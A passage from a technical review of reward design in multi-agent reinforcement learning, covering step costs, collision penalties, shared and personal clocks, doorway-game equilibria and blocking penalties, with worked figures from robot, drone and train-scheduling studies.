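Here, T is the time the agent expects to need under its current policy. Early in training, when the agent mostly wanders, T may be hundreds of steps even if a competent agent could reach the goal in ten. An agent that learns to crash at this stage may never discover the shorter route. With several agents, T also depends on what the others do. A robot stuck behind two others in a deadlock can reasonably expect a long wait.

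*Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) sets the step cost c so that the total over a whole episode does not exceed the arrival reward, and arriving therefore always leaves a net gain. The step cost is 0.0001, the collision penalty is 0.5 and the arrival reward is 1. This rule does not by itself make a collision that ends the episode worse than running out of time. That requires the collision penalty K to exceed the total step cost of an episode, which at these values means a time limit below 5,000 steps.

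Designers can also check the ranking directly before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which deals with single cars, compares the returns of a successful drive, a car that never moves, and a drive that goes well until a crash halfway. Idling should rank between the other two, as it did for two of the papers examined. Designers can use the same returns to calculate the crash rate at which an agent is indifferent between driving and idling. A reward that passes the ranking test can still encourage terrible driving. With returns of 10 for success, −5 for idling and −10 for a crash, for example, the agent prefers driving as long as it crashes on fewer than three of every four drives.

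#### Evidence from drones and a robot arm

With a team reward, one agent's crash can stop the step costs for every agent by ending the episode. In *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eckel and Meeß (2026) trained simulated drones to escort a moving target in formation. Each drone lost up to 1 per step for straying from the target or the formation. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and a drone that hit the ground or another drone ended the episode and received a fixed penalty. Since a drone could lose at most 200 by flying to the end, Eckel and Meeß set the penalty at 200 for most tasks and at 500 for a task with eight drones. When they reduced the 500 penalty to 320, ending the episode immediately became a local optimum (a policy that small changes do not improve), and HASAC, one of the comparison methods, learned that policy.

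The threshold for the team probably explains this. The threshold for an individual does not, because no single drone could lose 320 by flying on. The team reward adds up all eight drones' losses, so if each loses an average of 0.2 per step, the team loses 320 over a full episode, which equals the penalty for one drone hitting the ground. HASAC evaluates actions with a single critic for the whole team. The per-step penalties vary with the drones' positions, so they are not strictly step costs, but a crash stops them just as it would stop step costs.

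The closest experiment with a constant step cost has only one agent. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars that did not appear in its observations. The reward subtracted 0.05 per step, 0.2 for a collision and an amount that grew with the arm's distance from the goal, and it added 5 on arrival. The discount factor was 0.99, and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the arm's collision rate during training went to 100% unless the reward included a safety term that penalised coming within 8 cm of a pillar. Hao therefore let the arm pass through the pillars in the main experiments and applied the 0.2 penalty at each step inside one.

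The inequality predicts this collapse for an arm that has not learned to reach its target. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, the step costs over five steps already exceed the collision penalty, and over a hundred steps they total about 3.2. The inequality predicts that an arm that has learned to reach the target will not crash early, because a path of about half a metre takes little more than ten steps at full speed and the arrival reward outweighs the step costs along it. So if the arm did learn to crash early to avoid further step costs, it did so because it had not yet learned to reach the target.

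There is also a simpler explanation. The straight line to every goal ran through at least one pillar, so an arm that heads straight for the goal, as the distance penalty encourages, hits a pillar every time. If the collision ends the episode, the arm never discovers what lies beyond the pillar. This could happen with no step cost. Distinguishing the two explanations would require varying c alone, with terminal collisions, and checking whether the arm crashes sooner as c rises. Hao did not do this, and few experiments vary the step cost alone.

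The main experiments give firmer evidence of a different effect, which is that the safety term keeps the arm farther from the pillars. The arm passed 9.6 mm from them on average without the term and 47.9 mm with it. Hao argues that a step cost favours the shortest path, while a collision penalty is the same at any distance short of contact, so together they teach the arm to pass very close to the pillars. When the pillars' radius grew from 3 cm to 5.5 cm after training, the share of episodes in which the arm arrived without a collision fell from 92.5% to 9.5% without the term, but only from 94.3% to 89.4% with it. Keeping farther away made the path about 19% longer. These figures are averages over 30 training runs each, but all the runs used the same step cost, so they do not show how the distance would change if the step cost were lower.

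#### Other ways to stop paying

Step costs stop accumulating at the time limit, so an agent that cannot reach its goal by then incurs the same total whether it walks towards the goal or stands still. If the step cost depends on energy use, so that walking is penalised more than standing, the agent gets a higher return by standing still. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this by penalising each simulated pedestrian, at the time limit, for the energy it would need to reach its goal. One version assumes that the pedestrian walks the remaining distance in a straight line at the most efficient speed. Another uses its average speed towards the goal so far, with a minimum of 0.1 metres per second. Without this minimum, a pedestrian that had barely moved would receive a very large penalty, and one that had moved away from the goal would receive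 a reward.

A step cost can encourage agents to quit early if they are able to end the episode. In *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two agents search for several objects by sight and sound. The team loses 0.02 per step and 0.2 for each agent that calls "stop", and the episode ends if both call it before they have found everything. Quitting together therefore loses the team 0.4, the same as twenty steps of searching. A team that expects to earn nothing for more than twenty steps gets a higher return by quitting.

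### Personal and shared clocks

With multiple agents, the designer also has to decide when each agent's step cost ends. With individual step costs, each agent is penalized at every step until it reaches its goal. With a shared step cost, every agent is penalized until the last one arrives. A third option is to add up the individual step costs and give every agent the total, which is the full team reward applied to step costs.

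Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and whichever waits loses five steps. Without waiting, robot A would reach its goal in 10 steps and robot B in 30.

| | A arrives after | B arrives after | Total | Last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A goes first** | 10 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| **B goes first** | 15 | 30 | 45 | 30 |

If each robot incurs step costs only until it reaches its own goal, each gets more reward by going first. If the robots share the sum of those costs, neither order is better, because the total is 45 either way. If both incur step costs until the last robot arrives, both get more reward when B goes first, because B will be the last to arrive and A has time to spare.

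The shared clock has its own drawbacks. If B goes first, A can waste 15 steps without changing its reward. Agents that have already arrived keep incurring the step cost until a slow teammate arrives, which makes it harder for each agent to learn what its own actions achieved. If a collision would end the episode, the agents that have arrived also have an incentive to cause one, which they wouldn't have on a personal clock.

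Flatland, a train simulation from the Swiss Federal Railways and the company AIcrowd, combines a personal clock with a shared bonus. As Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020), in *Flatland-RL*, define it, each train loses 1 per step until it reaches its own station, and every train gains 1 when all have arrived. The designer multiplies the loss by α and the gain by β. There is no discounting, so if the episode ends at the last arrival, a train that arrives after Tᵢ steps receives

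gᵢ = −αTᵢ + β·1(all arrive)

Holding a train at a junction for d steps reduces its reward by αd. If the wait raises by Δp the chance that every train arrives, the train gains βΔp, so waiting is worthwhile only when βΔp > αd. If α and β are equal, no train gains by waiting even one step for another's sake, although it might wait to avoid getting stuck itself. If a ten-step wait raises the chance that every train arrives by 0.2, β must be more than fifty times α for the wait to be worthwhile.

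The bonus is also the same size no matter when the last train arrives, so β rewards the trains for all arriving but not for arriving sooner. Mohanty and colleagues describe α and β as settings for tuning collaboration, but their experiments compare learning algorithms and observations without varying either weight.

When agents share a reward, the total step cost depends on whether the designer applies it once to the team or to each member. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does both. The team loses 0.02 per step when searching for several objects, but each agent loses 0.02 when searching for a single object, so the pair loses 0.04. If the cost applies to each member, a larger team loses more for the same delay, and any fixed team bonus is smaller relative to that loss.

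Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the gap between arrival times directly. Their team reward for drones flying through mazes is

c₁s − c₂δ − c₃ΔT/T + b

where s is the progress of whichever drone has made least, δ is the distance gap between the drones, ΔT is the gap between their arrival times, T is the length of the episode and b is a set of bonuses and penalties for events such as joint arrival. (The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weights, and have nothing to do with the step cost c.)

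The gap term depends on the difference between the drones' arrival times, not on how long they take. If one drone would arrive at step 40 and the other at step 90, the first can close the gap by loitering for 50 steps, which helps neither drone. The term in s gives the first drone a reason to help the second, so the reward needs both terms.

With two drones, the full system brought both to their goals in 75% of 20 test flights through an unfamiliar maze, compared with 45% and 30% for two standard methods. But Su and Aouf also gave the drones a routine for escaping dead ends, a specialised network and recorded examples of success. They tested the system with each of those parts removed in turn but never changed the reward, so the tests don't show how much the reward contributed. The drones could also have learned to arrive together by imitation, because Su and Aouf discarded examples of joint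 success in which the drones arrived more than 100 steps apart. The tables report success, collisions and final distance, but not the number of steps between arrivals.

Giving each agent its own step cost can encourage selfish behaviour. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to find paths across a crowded grid, with no step cost while an agent rested on its goal. In a purely selfish version, agents hurried to their goals and stayed there, even when they were blocking others and moving aside would have ended the episode sooner and given every agent more reward. Sartoretti and colleagues briefly tried giving joint rewards to agents within sight of one another, noticed no difference, and tried other remedies, including a penalty for blocking. An incentive to help may have little effect if agents see only a small area around themselves and cannot connect staying on their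 own goals to another agent's delay.

### Charging more for standing still

PRIMAL also has the best-known idle penalty. It penalizes a move by 0.3, standing still away from the goal by 0.5, and a collision by 2. Sartoretti and colleagues added the extra 0.2 for standing still to encourage exploration, and report that removing it led to poor convergence. They suggest that the reinforcement learning signal may then have conflicted with the signal from the expert demonstrations that PRIMAL also learns from. This is one of the few experiments to change a per-step penalty on its own, but they report it in one sentence and give no figures.

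The extra penalty for standing still might also help early in training, when agents that move may run into others. If a move has probability p of causing a collision, its expected immediate penalty is 0.3 + 2p, which is less than the 0.5 penalty for standing still as long as p is below 0.1. Without the extra penalty, any risk of collision makes moving worse than standing still in the short run, and agents that have not yet learned to value progress may stop moving.

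But an idle penalty also charges agents for being polite. A robot that waits four steps for a doorway to clear loses 2, whereas one that walks round a square of four free cells and ends up where it started loses only 1.2, and may get in somebody's way as it does so. (In training, PRIMAL stops agents from stepping straight back to the cell they have just left, which rules out simple pacing.)

*ALPHA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from a team that includes Sartoretti, dropped the extra penalty for waiting. Its maps have rooms, long corridors and doors that admit one agent at a time. He and colleagues argue that agents need patience on such maps and that pointless movement causes blockages. ALPHA therefore gives moving and waiting the same penalty of 0.3, and SYLPH later did the same.

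ALPHA did much better than PRIMAL on such maps. With eight agents on a 20-by-20 grid, it brought every agent to its goal in all 100 tests, while PRIMAL did so in 67. With 32 agents, ALPHA succeeded in 78 tests and PRIMAL in 2. It is unknown whether equal charges helped, because ALPHA's agents also had information about the whole map, a different network and a different learning algorithm, and its ablation study tested the network and the map information but not the idle charge. Equal charges evidently did not prevent ALPHA from learning, so the surcharge that PRIMAL needed is not a general requirement.

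He and colleagues also removed the arrival reward from ALPHA because they thought a high one might encourage bad decisions. Every reward is now zero or negative, and an agent can avoid negative rewards only by resting on its goal without blocking anyone. An episode ends only when all agents are on their goals or time runs out. If collisions also ended it, agents would have a reason to crash, since that would spare them further negative rewards.

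## Collision penalties

A collision penalty gives an agent a reason to hold back when a step cost encourages it to hurry. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty (K), which events trigger it, which agents receive it, whether a collision ends the episode, and whether a hard crash is penalized more than a light touch.

### What counts as a collision, and who pays

On a grid, the most obvious collision is when two agents occupy the same cell. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of path planning for many agents, also counts a swap, in which two neighbours exchange cells in the same step. If a simulator checked only for shared cells, agents that met head-on in a corridor would learn to pass through each other. The survey also illustrates a cycle, in which several agents each move into the cell that the next one is leaving. Real robots could do this if their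 moves were perfectly synchronized, so whether to penalize it depends on how precisely they move.

In continuous space, a collision can mean contact or proximity. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts two agents as colliding when they are less than 0.2 apart, although it uses the count to enforce a limit on collisions rather than to apply a fixed penalty. A larger threshold leaves more room for error, but it can also cause an ordinary pass through a narrow gap to be counted as a collision.

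The simplest rule penalizes both agents in a collision. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) instead penalizes movement. A robot loses 1 if it tries to enter an occupied cell, or a cell that another robot is trying to enter at the same time. Two robots that try to swap cells are therefore both penalized, but a stationary robot is not penalized when another drives into it. This makes the penalty easier to learn from, because it follows directly from the agent's own action. However, it gives a robot parked in a corridor no incentive to make room. SYLPH's tie rule was even more selective, penalizing only the more considerate of two colliding agents.

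A、whole team can also share a collision penalty. *One for All, All for One* (2026) plans routes through mazes with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into paths step by step. Each agent has its own penalty for coming too close to a wall, and all agents share a penalty for coming too close to each other, averaged over all pairs. Two agents form one pair and eight form 28, so if the penalty's weight stays the same, a near miss between two agents counts for 1/28 as much in the larger team.

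### Fixed and graded penalties

A fixed collision penalty gives an agent no reason to keep its distance from obstacles, which is why Hao's robot arm passed very close to the pillars. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

A graded penalty starts before contact. Hao's safety term, for each pillar, was proportional to

((0.08 − distance)/0.08)²

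for distances between 0 and 0.08 metres, and zero beyond that. At 4 cm the arm lost a quarter of what it lost at the surface. This term produced the wide margin that the larger fixed penalty mostly failed to produce, and it eliminated collisions at least eight times earlier in training. There was only one agent and the pillars merely drifted around fixed positions, so the experiment does not show how two agents would behave if each were trying to keep its distance from the other.

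A penalty can also depend on how hard the collision is. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button inside a box. Touching any other part of the box reduced the arm's reward by 0.2·tanh(F/20) per step, where F is the largest contact force. The function tanh rises quickly from 0 and then levels off at 1, so the penalty was small for a light touch and never exceeded 0.2 per step.

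A penalty can have a smaller effect than its nominal size suggests. In another task, Braun and colleagues set the collision penalty to 100 but limited the reward at each step to between −1 and 2. A collision therefore reduced the reward only to −1, which is 3 below the upper limit.

### Whether a collision ends the episode

If a collision ends the episode, the agent loses about K + V, where K is the collision penalty and V is the return it could expect from carrying on. If V is negative because of step costs, ending the episode benefits the agent, which creates an incentive to crash early.

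*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) lets simulated cars continue after a crash. A car gains 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, so a car that crashes once and still arrives finishes with 0.25. If the crash ended the episode, the same car would finish with −0.75. Ignoring discounting, if a car would otherwise have arrived, the crash would lower its total reward by 0.75 when the episode continues and by 1.75 when it ends, even though the collision penalty is the same.

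Ending the episode at a collision also prevents the agent from gaining experience beyond the point where it usually crashes. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) avoids this by recording the collision as the end of the episode for learning while letting the simulation continue. The estimated value of the colliding action therefore includes the penalty but no later reward. The robot continues from the point of impact until it reaches its collision limit. The learner also records the next step if it causes another collision, but discards it if it gets the robot clear, because any collision ends the trial in the final tests and the robot would never need to recover.

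### The doorway game for selfish robots

In the doorway game, each robot loses K in a crash. A robot that waits loses cd, the step cost for a delay of d steps, whatever the other robot does. If the other robot goes with probability q, a robot that goes loses Kq on average. A selfish robot should therefore go when q is below cd/K and wait when q is above it.

If K is less than cd, cd/K is greater than 1 and q can never reach it, so both robots go and collide every time. When K is between cd/2 and cd, they would lose less by taking turns, since each would then lose cd/2 on average. But a robot that waits while the other still goes increases its own loss.

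If K is greater than cd, there are two equilibria in which one robot always goes and the other always waits. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each robot goes with probability

p = cd/K

At this probability, going and waiting carry the same expected penalty for the other robot, so neither robot can gain by changing its behavior. Both robots go with probability p², exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p), and both wait with probability (1 − p)². The table shows the results for cd = 0.6, which corresponds to a two-step wait at SYLPH's step cost of 0.3.

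| Collision penalty K | Each robot goes | They collide | One passes | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.09% | 6% | 94% |

Raising the collision penalty K from 2 to 20 makes collisions a hundred times rarer, but both robots then wait in 94% of encounters instead of 49%. The chance that one of them gets through falls from 42% to 6%. This chance is at most 50%, which it reaches when K is twice cd.

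A larger penalty doesn't change the robots' expected loss in the symmetric equilibrium. A robot that waits always loses cd, and one that goes loses the same amount on average, so each robot loses 0.6 in the last three rows of the table. The return would be the same for these designs, although the collision rate ranges from 25% to 0.09%. In either of the other two equilibria, the robot that goes loses nothing and only the other loses 0.6.

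The right size for K also depends on how long a robot has to wait. SYLPH's collision penalty of 2 is more than three times the 0.6 a robot would lose in a two-step delay, but slightly less than the 2.1 it would lose in a seven-step delay. If a doorway took seven steps to clear, two selfish robots with those weights would both go.

#### If the robots can choose again

The table counts each encounter as over after one choice, but two robots that have both waited are still at the doorway. Suppose they each lose c for that step and then choose again, as many times as necessary. Going still costs Kp on average. Waiting costs cd if the other robot goes. If the other robot waits too, it costs c plus the cost of facing the same choice again, which at equilibrium is Kp. Without discounting, the two options cost the same when

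Kp = p·cd + (1 − p)(c + Kp)

which simplifies to

Kp² − c(d − 1)p − c = 0

With c = 0.3 and d = 2, each robot goes with probability p = 0.47 when the collision penalty K is 2 and p = 0.13 when K is 20. The share of encounters that end in a collision, p/(2 − p), falls from about 31% to about 7%, and the average number of steps for which both robots wait rises from 0.4 to 3.1. Raising the penalty tenfold therefore prevents fewer collisions than it would in the single-choice game, because every extra round is another chance to collide. The deadlock is also milder, since it lasts only about three steps on average.

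That is only true if the robots keep choosing at random. But designers often make trained agents always take their most probable action. With K at 2, waiting is the more probable action in both versions of the game, so two robots running the same policy would wait at the doorway until the episode ended. With K just above cd, going is the more probable action, so the two robots would always crash.

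### Hawks and doves on a grid

Reddi and Vinnicombe's experiment resembles the doorway game. One agent learned to cross a grid in a straight line, and the other learned to give way. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, and a collision ended the episode. The avoiding agent stepped aside when the two met head-on and waited when their paths crossed at a right angle. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected the agents to share the burden of avoiding each other.

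They explain the result by ranking the returns. Going straight while the other agent avoids is best, avoiding is worse, and colliding is worst. The doorway game has the same ranking when K is greater than cd. The hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price used in 1973 to study conflict between animals, also has this ranking. In the standard version, a hawk fights for a resource, a dove backs down, and two hawks injure each other. If the harm from injury outweighs the value of the resource, the best reply is to play dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove.

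This also suggests why the agents did not settle on the symmetric equilibrium. If agent A goes with probability slightly above cd/K, agent B does better to wait every time, and once B always waits, A does better to go every time. Small differences between separate learners therefore tend to grow, even if they arise only because one agent happened to find its goal first.

Reddi and Vinnicombe's short paper shows that two separate learners can reach one of the unequal equilibria. This outcome is efficient but unfair, because the same agent gives way every time. The paper keeps the penalty fixed and reports no penalty values, returns or collision rates. It does not test whether the threshold matches the one in the doorway game.

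### Penalties that stop agents from acting

In the doorway game, a large penalty makes robots wait for each other. It can also stop an agent from attempting the task. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s and earns a reward R, or causes a collision with probability k and incurs a penalty K. Trying is worthwhile only when sR > kK. With R = 10 and K = 20, a skilled agent that succeeds 95% of the time and collides 2% of the time gains 9.1 per attempt on average. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time and collides 50% of the time loses 9.5. If the beginner stops trying as a result, it never gets the practice it needs to become skilled.

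Braun and colleagues produced this outcome deliberately with their button-pressing arm. The arm was the only agent in the experiment, so it was avoiding contact with objects rather than with other learners. They raised the collision penalty substantially, but did not report by how much, and trained the arm with Domino, an existing method for learning several different solutions to the same task. The resulting policies never touched the button, and their returns were close to zero.

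Pressing the button was still a good choice under the larger penalty. Braun and colleagues' own method first searches over whole movements, then gives the best ones to the learner as examples. With the same raised penalty, all its policies pressed the button, and their returns were much higher than Domino's. Doing nothing was therefore a local optimum that the learner could escape if it had already been given a successful example. The comparison covered five training runs per method.

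Arms could also learn to avoid the task at the normal penalty. When Braun and colleagues added random noise to the policy network's parameters to encourage exploration, the arm often hit the box, and most of the final policies avoided the button. So the largest penalty at which an agent still learns the task depends partly on how often its exploration method causes collisions.

Freezing also occurs with several agents. In *IMAGINE*, Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) trained teams of up to three simulated drones to map an unfamiliar building. In early versions with collision penalties, the drones stayed still to avoid collisions. Leite and colleagues attribute the fix to rewarding only newly mapped area instead of the total area mapped so far. With a reward for the total, drones could avoid collisions by staying still and continue to receive reward for area they had already mapped. With a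 reward for new area, a team that stays still receives no reward.

The paper's final reward has no collision penalty, so removing the penalty may have helped as much as changing the area term. The paper gives an example of how the penalty and the area term would trade off. One unit of area is the most a drone could map in one step at full speed. If the penalty for a collision is 3 units, a drone mapping at the maximum rate should accept a collision risk of up to one in three per step. Near the end of the task, when it finds perhaps 0.03 units per step, it should accept only one in a hundred. The same penalty can therefore be too weak at the start of an episode and strong enough near the end to stop the drones before they have finished.

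### Collisions between competitors

In competitive tasks, an agent may benefit from its opponent's crash. If the rewards are fully opposed, so that each agent gains whatever the other loses, a collision penalty of K has no effect when both agents crash, because each loses K for its own crash and gains K for the other's. The designer therefore has to keep the collision penalty out of the opposed part of the reward.

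Even then, an agent does better to ram its opponent if it gains more from the opponent's crash than it loses from its own penalty and the future reward it gives up. An agent about to lose has little future reward to give up, so it has the strongest incentive to ram. Two 2026 studies of competing drones deal with this differently.

#### Drone racing

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained small quadrotors to race through gates at up to 22 metres per second. They did all the training in simulation, then raced real drones against each other and against a five-time Swiss champion.

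At each step, a drone's reward is

progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + ranking reward

Progress is the number of metres by which the drone has got closer to the next gate. The rotation penalty discourages violent turning. The ranking reward is 0.01 per step for the leader of four drones and 0.0025 for the last. The proximity penalty applies when the nearest opponent is less than 0.2 metres away, and equals

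(0.01v + 1)·exp(−7x)

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and x is 0 at the collision distance of 0.1 metres and 1 at 0.2 metres.

The drones fly a 75-metre lap in about five seconds and choose an action 50 times a second, so they cover roughly 0.3 metres per step and earn a progress reward of about 0.3. At that speed, the proximity penalty is 1.15 at the collision distance, but it falls to about 0.28 at 2 cm beyond that distance and 0.03 at 5 cm beyond it. It therefore outweighs the progress reward only when two drones are almost touching. Two drones on crossing paths could go from outside the penalty zone to a collision in a single step, so the penalty mainly affects drones flying side by side.

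A collision between drones incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.01v, where v is the impact speed in metres per second, so the penalty rises only slightly, from 1.05 at 5 metres per second to 1.2 at 20. The collision also ends the episode, except in a random 10% of cases. In those cases the episode continues after the penalty so that the drones learn to recover, because real drones sometimes survive a light contact. Hitting a gate incurs a penalty of 1 plus an amount that grows with the square of the drone's distance from its proper path.

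A drone that crashes out of the race loses more from missing future rewards than from the penalty itself. With Geles and colleagues' discount factor of 0.985, a reward of 0.3 per step that continues forever is worth about 20. The drone therefore loses around 20 in future progress rewards and only 1.15 in penalties. This also discourages ramming, since the ranking reward is far too small to make up for the lost progress.

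Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient on speed in both the proximity penalty and the collision penalty. Higher values made the drones slower but less likely to crash. At the chosen value of 0.01, four identical drones completed over 89% of the race on average. Because the coefficient affects both penalties, their separate effects are unknown.

The drones' training partners also had a large effect on how much of the race they completed. Geles and colleagues compared several training methods over 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Drones that trained alone flew the fastest laps, averaging 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most races. Drones that trained against their own earlier versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the race. League play added a fixed set of other opponents, including reckless ones that had trained alone. Drones trained this way completed more of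 the race than those trained by any other method and averaged 4.96 seconds, 0.03 seconds slower than the drones that trained alone.

In separate tests, identical drones raced in groups of one to eight. The average crash rate was 23.30% for drones trained with league play and 77.99% for drones trained alone. In four-drone races, the drones trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate because they all chose the same line. But they won the mixed races most often, so a designer who cared only about first place might still prefer them.

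Another method trained four drones together, each with its own network. They learned complementary racing lines and almost never hit each other. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60%. The unequal equilibria in the doorway game have the same weakness. A robot that has learned always to go is safe with a partner that always waits, but it will crash into another robot that always goes. A low collision rate among agents that trained together is therefore weak evidence that they will be safe with others.

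Drones trained with league play did better with unfamiliar opponents, including the human champion. In five one-on-one races, the drone completed the full distance every time, while the pilot averaged 53% of it. In four races with three drones and the pilot, the drones averaged 92% and the pilot 58%, although he had completed all ten of his solo trials. Geles and colleagues observed that he took more risks when he was behind, and he agreed. The drones did not, probably in part because moving from last place to first adds only 0.0075 to the reward per step, about a fortieth of the reward for normal progress. There were few races, and the drones, unlike the pilot, had precise positions from a motion-capture system.

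The order of training may also have kept the drones from freezing. At first, opponents were invisible and could not collide with the learning drone, so it learned to race before it had to avoid them. By the time collisions with opponents were possible, it was already receiving large rewards for progress, so it had good reason to keep flying.

#### Pursuit with nets

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated drones to catch a fourth in nets hanging below them. Gavin and Bronz used different penalties for different collisions. A single penalty for all contact would suit this task poorly, because the pursuers have to come very close to their target without hitting each other.

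| Event | Reward | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| A pursuer nets the evader | +10 for every pursuer, −10 for the evader | Yes |
| A pursuer's body touches the evader's | −0.1 for both while contact lasts | No |
| Two pursuers collide | −10 for each | Yes |
| A drone hits the ground or leaves the arena | −30 for that drone | Yes |
| Each step without a catch | −0.04 for each pursuer, +0.04 for the evader | No |

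The mild penalty for touching the evader lets the pursuers learn to avoid contact gradually without giving up the chase. A hundred steps of contact cancel out one catch. Gavin and Bronz also tried mild penalties for collisions between pursuers, but found that the team was slower to learn to spread out. They made those collisions terminal and raised the penalty to 10, the value of a catch. They give no figures for this comparison.

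The penalty for crashing into the ground is three times as large as the reward for a catch. Based on these two terms alone, a pursuer should attempt a risky dive only if a catch is more than three times as likely as a crash.

Gavin and Bronz give neither side anything when the other crashes, so that the drones learn to pursue and evade rather than to force each other into the ground. If the crash penalty had been zero-sum, with the pursuers gaining 30 whenever the evader lost 30, forcing a crash would have been worth three times as much to the pursuers as a catch.

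This removes the direct reward for forcing a crash, but agents can still benefit when an opponent crashes. A crash ends the episode, so an evader about to lose 10 by being caught does better if a pursuer crashes first. If the evader crashes, the pursuers stop incurring step costs, although they lose the chance of a catch. To remove these incentives, a designer would have to let the remaining drones continue after a crash.

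In a competitive game, an agent can also learn to exploit its opponents' penalties. The pursuers were penalized so heavily for leaving the arena that they tended to avoid its walls, and the evader learned to fly close to the walls. Gavin and Bronz responded by penalizing only the evader for entering a buffer zone along each wall.

The results below are for five kinds of pursuer, each tested against the strongest evader for 10,000 episodes. The catch, escape and crash rates add up to about 100%.

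| Pursuers | Caught the evader | Evader escaped | A drone crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception formula, no mutual avoidance | 2.9% | 27.1% | 69.9% |
| Attraction to the evader, repulsion from walls and teammates | 0.5% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Learned against a scripted evader | 3.5% | 11.9% | 84.6% |
| Learned against the latest evader only | 22.5% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Learned against a range of past evaders | 88.4% | 3.4% | 8.2% |

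The pursuers in the second row crashed least but almost never caught the evader, because they followed it without getting ahead. A low crash rate can therefore be a sign of failure, so a designer has to read it alongside the task success rate.

The three learned teams had the same penalties, yet their crash rates against this evader ranged from 8.2% to 84.6%. As in the racing study, crash rates depended heavily on the opponents an agent trained against. Almost all the crashes in the third row involved only pursuers. The evader received no reward for those crashes, but each one prevented a possible catch.

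Gavin and Bronz ran all their tests in simulation, in an arena without obstacles, and gave every drone the exact positions of the others. In their reported experiments, they varied the opponents and the flight controls but not the penalties, so the results show that this set of penalties can work but don't show whether each one is necessary.

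## Penalties for failing to help

A failure-to-help penalty (h) lowers an agent's reward for something it did not do, such as moving out of a corridor that another robot needed. To apply it, the designer has to establish that the agent could have acted differently and that some other agent would have benefited. Suppose agent j would still need Dⱼ(a) steps to reach its goal if agent i took action a. Agent i then fails to help by choosing aᵢ if

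Dⱼ(aᵢ) − Dⱼ(a′ᵢ) > τ

for some other agent j and some action a′ᵢ that was open to agent i. The tolerance τ keeps trivial delays from counting.

An idle penalty needs no such test, because it applies to any agent that stands still, whether or not it is in somebody's way.

A penalty for failing to help is based on how much better agent j would have fared if agent i had acted differently, while a penalty for harm is based on how much better j would have fared if i had been absent. Both penalties apply to a robot parked in a corridor where another robot needs to pass, because the other robot would get through sooner if the parked one moved or were absent. If a robot stands by while another struggles with a heavy table, only the penalty for failing to help applies. The bystander could have helped, but it has done no harm because the table would be just as heavy without it there.

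If helping lowers an agent's reward by k and the test catches a failure to help with probability q, a selfish agent facing a penalty h helps when qh > k. A very large h makes the agent help even when it loses more reward than it saves the other agent. If the test catches every failure, the designer can avoid this by setting h equal to the other agent's loss, because the agent then weighs that loss like its own.

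### Robots parked on their goals

PRIMAL's selfish agents stayed on their goals and would not let others past, although they had a reason to move. Sartoretti and colleagues gave every agent a reward of 20 when all of them were on their goals at the same time. An agent resting on its goal loses nothing, while one that steps off, waits once and returns loses 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. (It has to wait because PRIMAL doesn't let agents step straight back.) With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 20 is worth more than 1.1 if it arrives within 56 steps. An agent that knew its move would let the team finish by then should have moved even without a penalty for blocking others.

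But the agents trained in groups of eight, and one agent's move completes the task only if all the others also reach their goals. If stepping aside had a one-in-ten chance of determining whether the group completed the task, it would be worthwhile only if the final reward arrived within 11 steps. The agents also saw only a 10-by-10 window around themselves, so they had little chance of learning that stepping aside could lead to the final reward.

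Sartoretti and colleagues add a penalty of 2 for an agent that stays on its goal while blocking another. To detect blocking, they use A*, a standard search for shortest paths. They compute the length of an agent's path to its goal with all the other agents in place, then again with each of the others removed in turn. If removing an agent shortens the path by more than 10 steps, that agent counts as blocking. With eight agents, a full check takes 64 searches.

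The test counts long delays as well as complete obstruction because an agent sees only a limited window around itself. If a detour lies outside that window, the agent can't be sure it exists, and Sartoretti and colleagues thought it illogical to send the agent that way when its neighbour could move. They set the tolerance at 10 steps to match the size of the window.

At these values, an agent loses 1.1 in reward by stepping aside for a moment and 2 by staying. A longer wait is also worthwhile if the penalty applies at every step, since the agent loses 0.5 per step off the goal and 2 per step blocking. Stepping aside usually raises the pair's combined reward too. The blocked agent would lose over 3 from a delay of more than ten steps, while the blocker loses 2.6 even if it has to wait four steps before returning.

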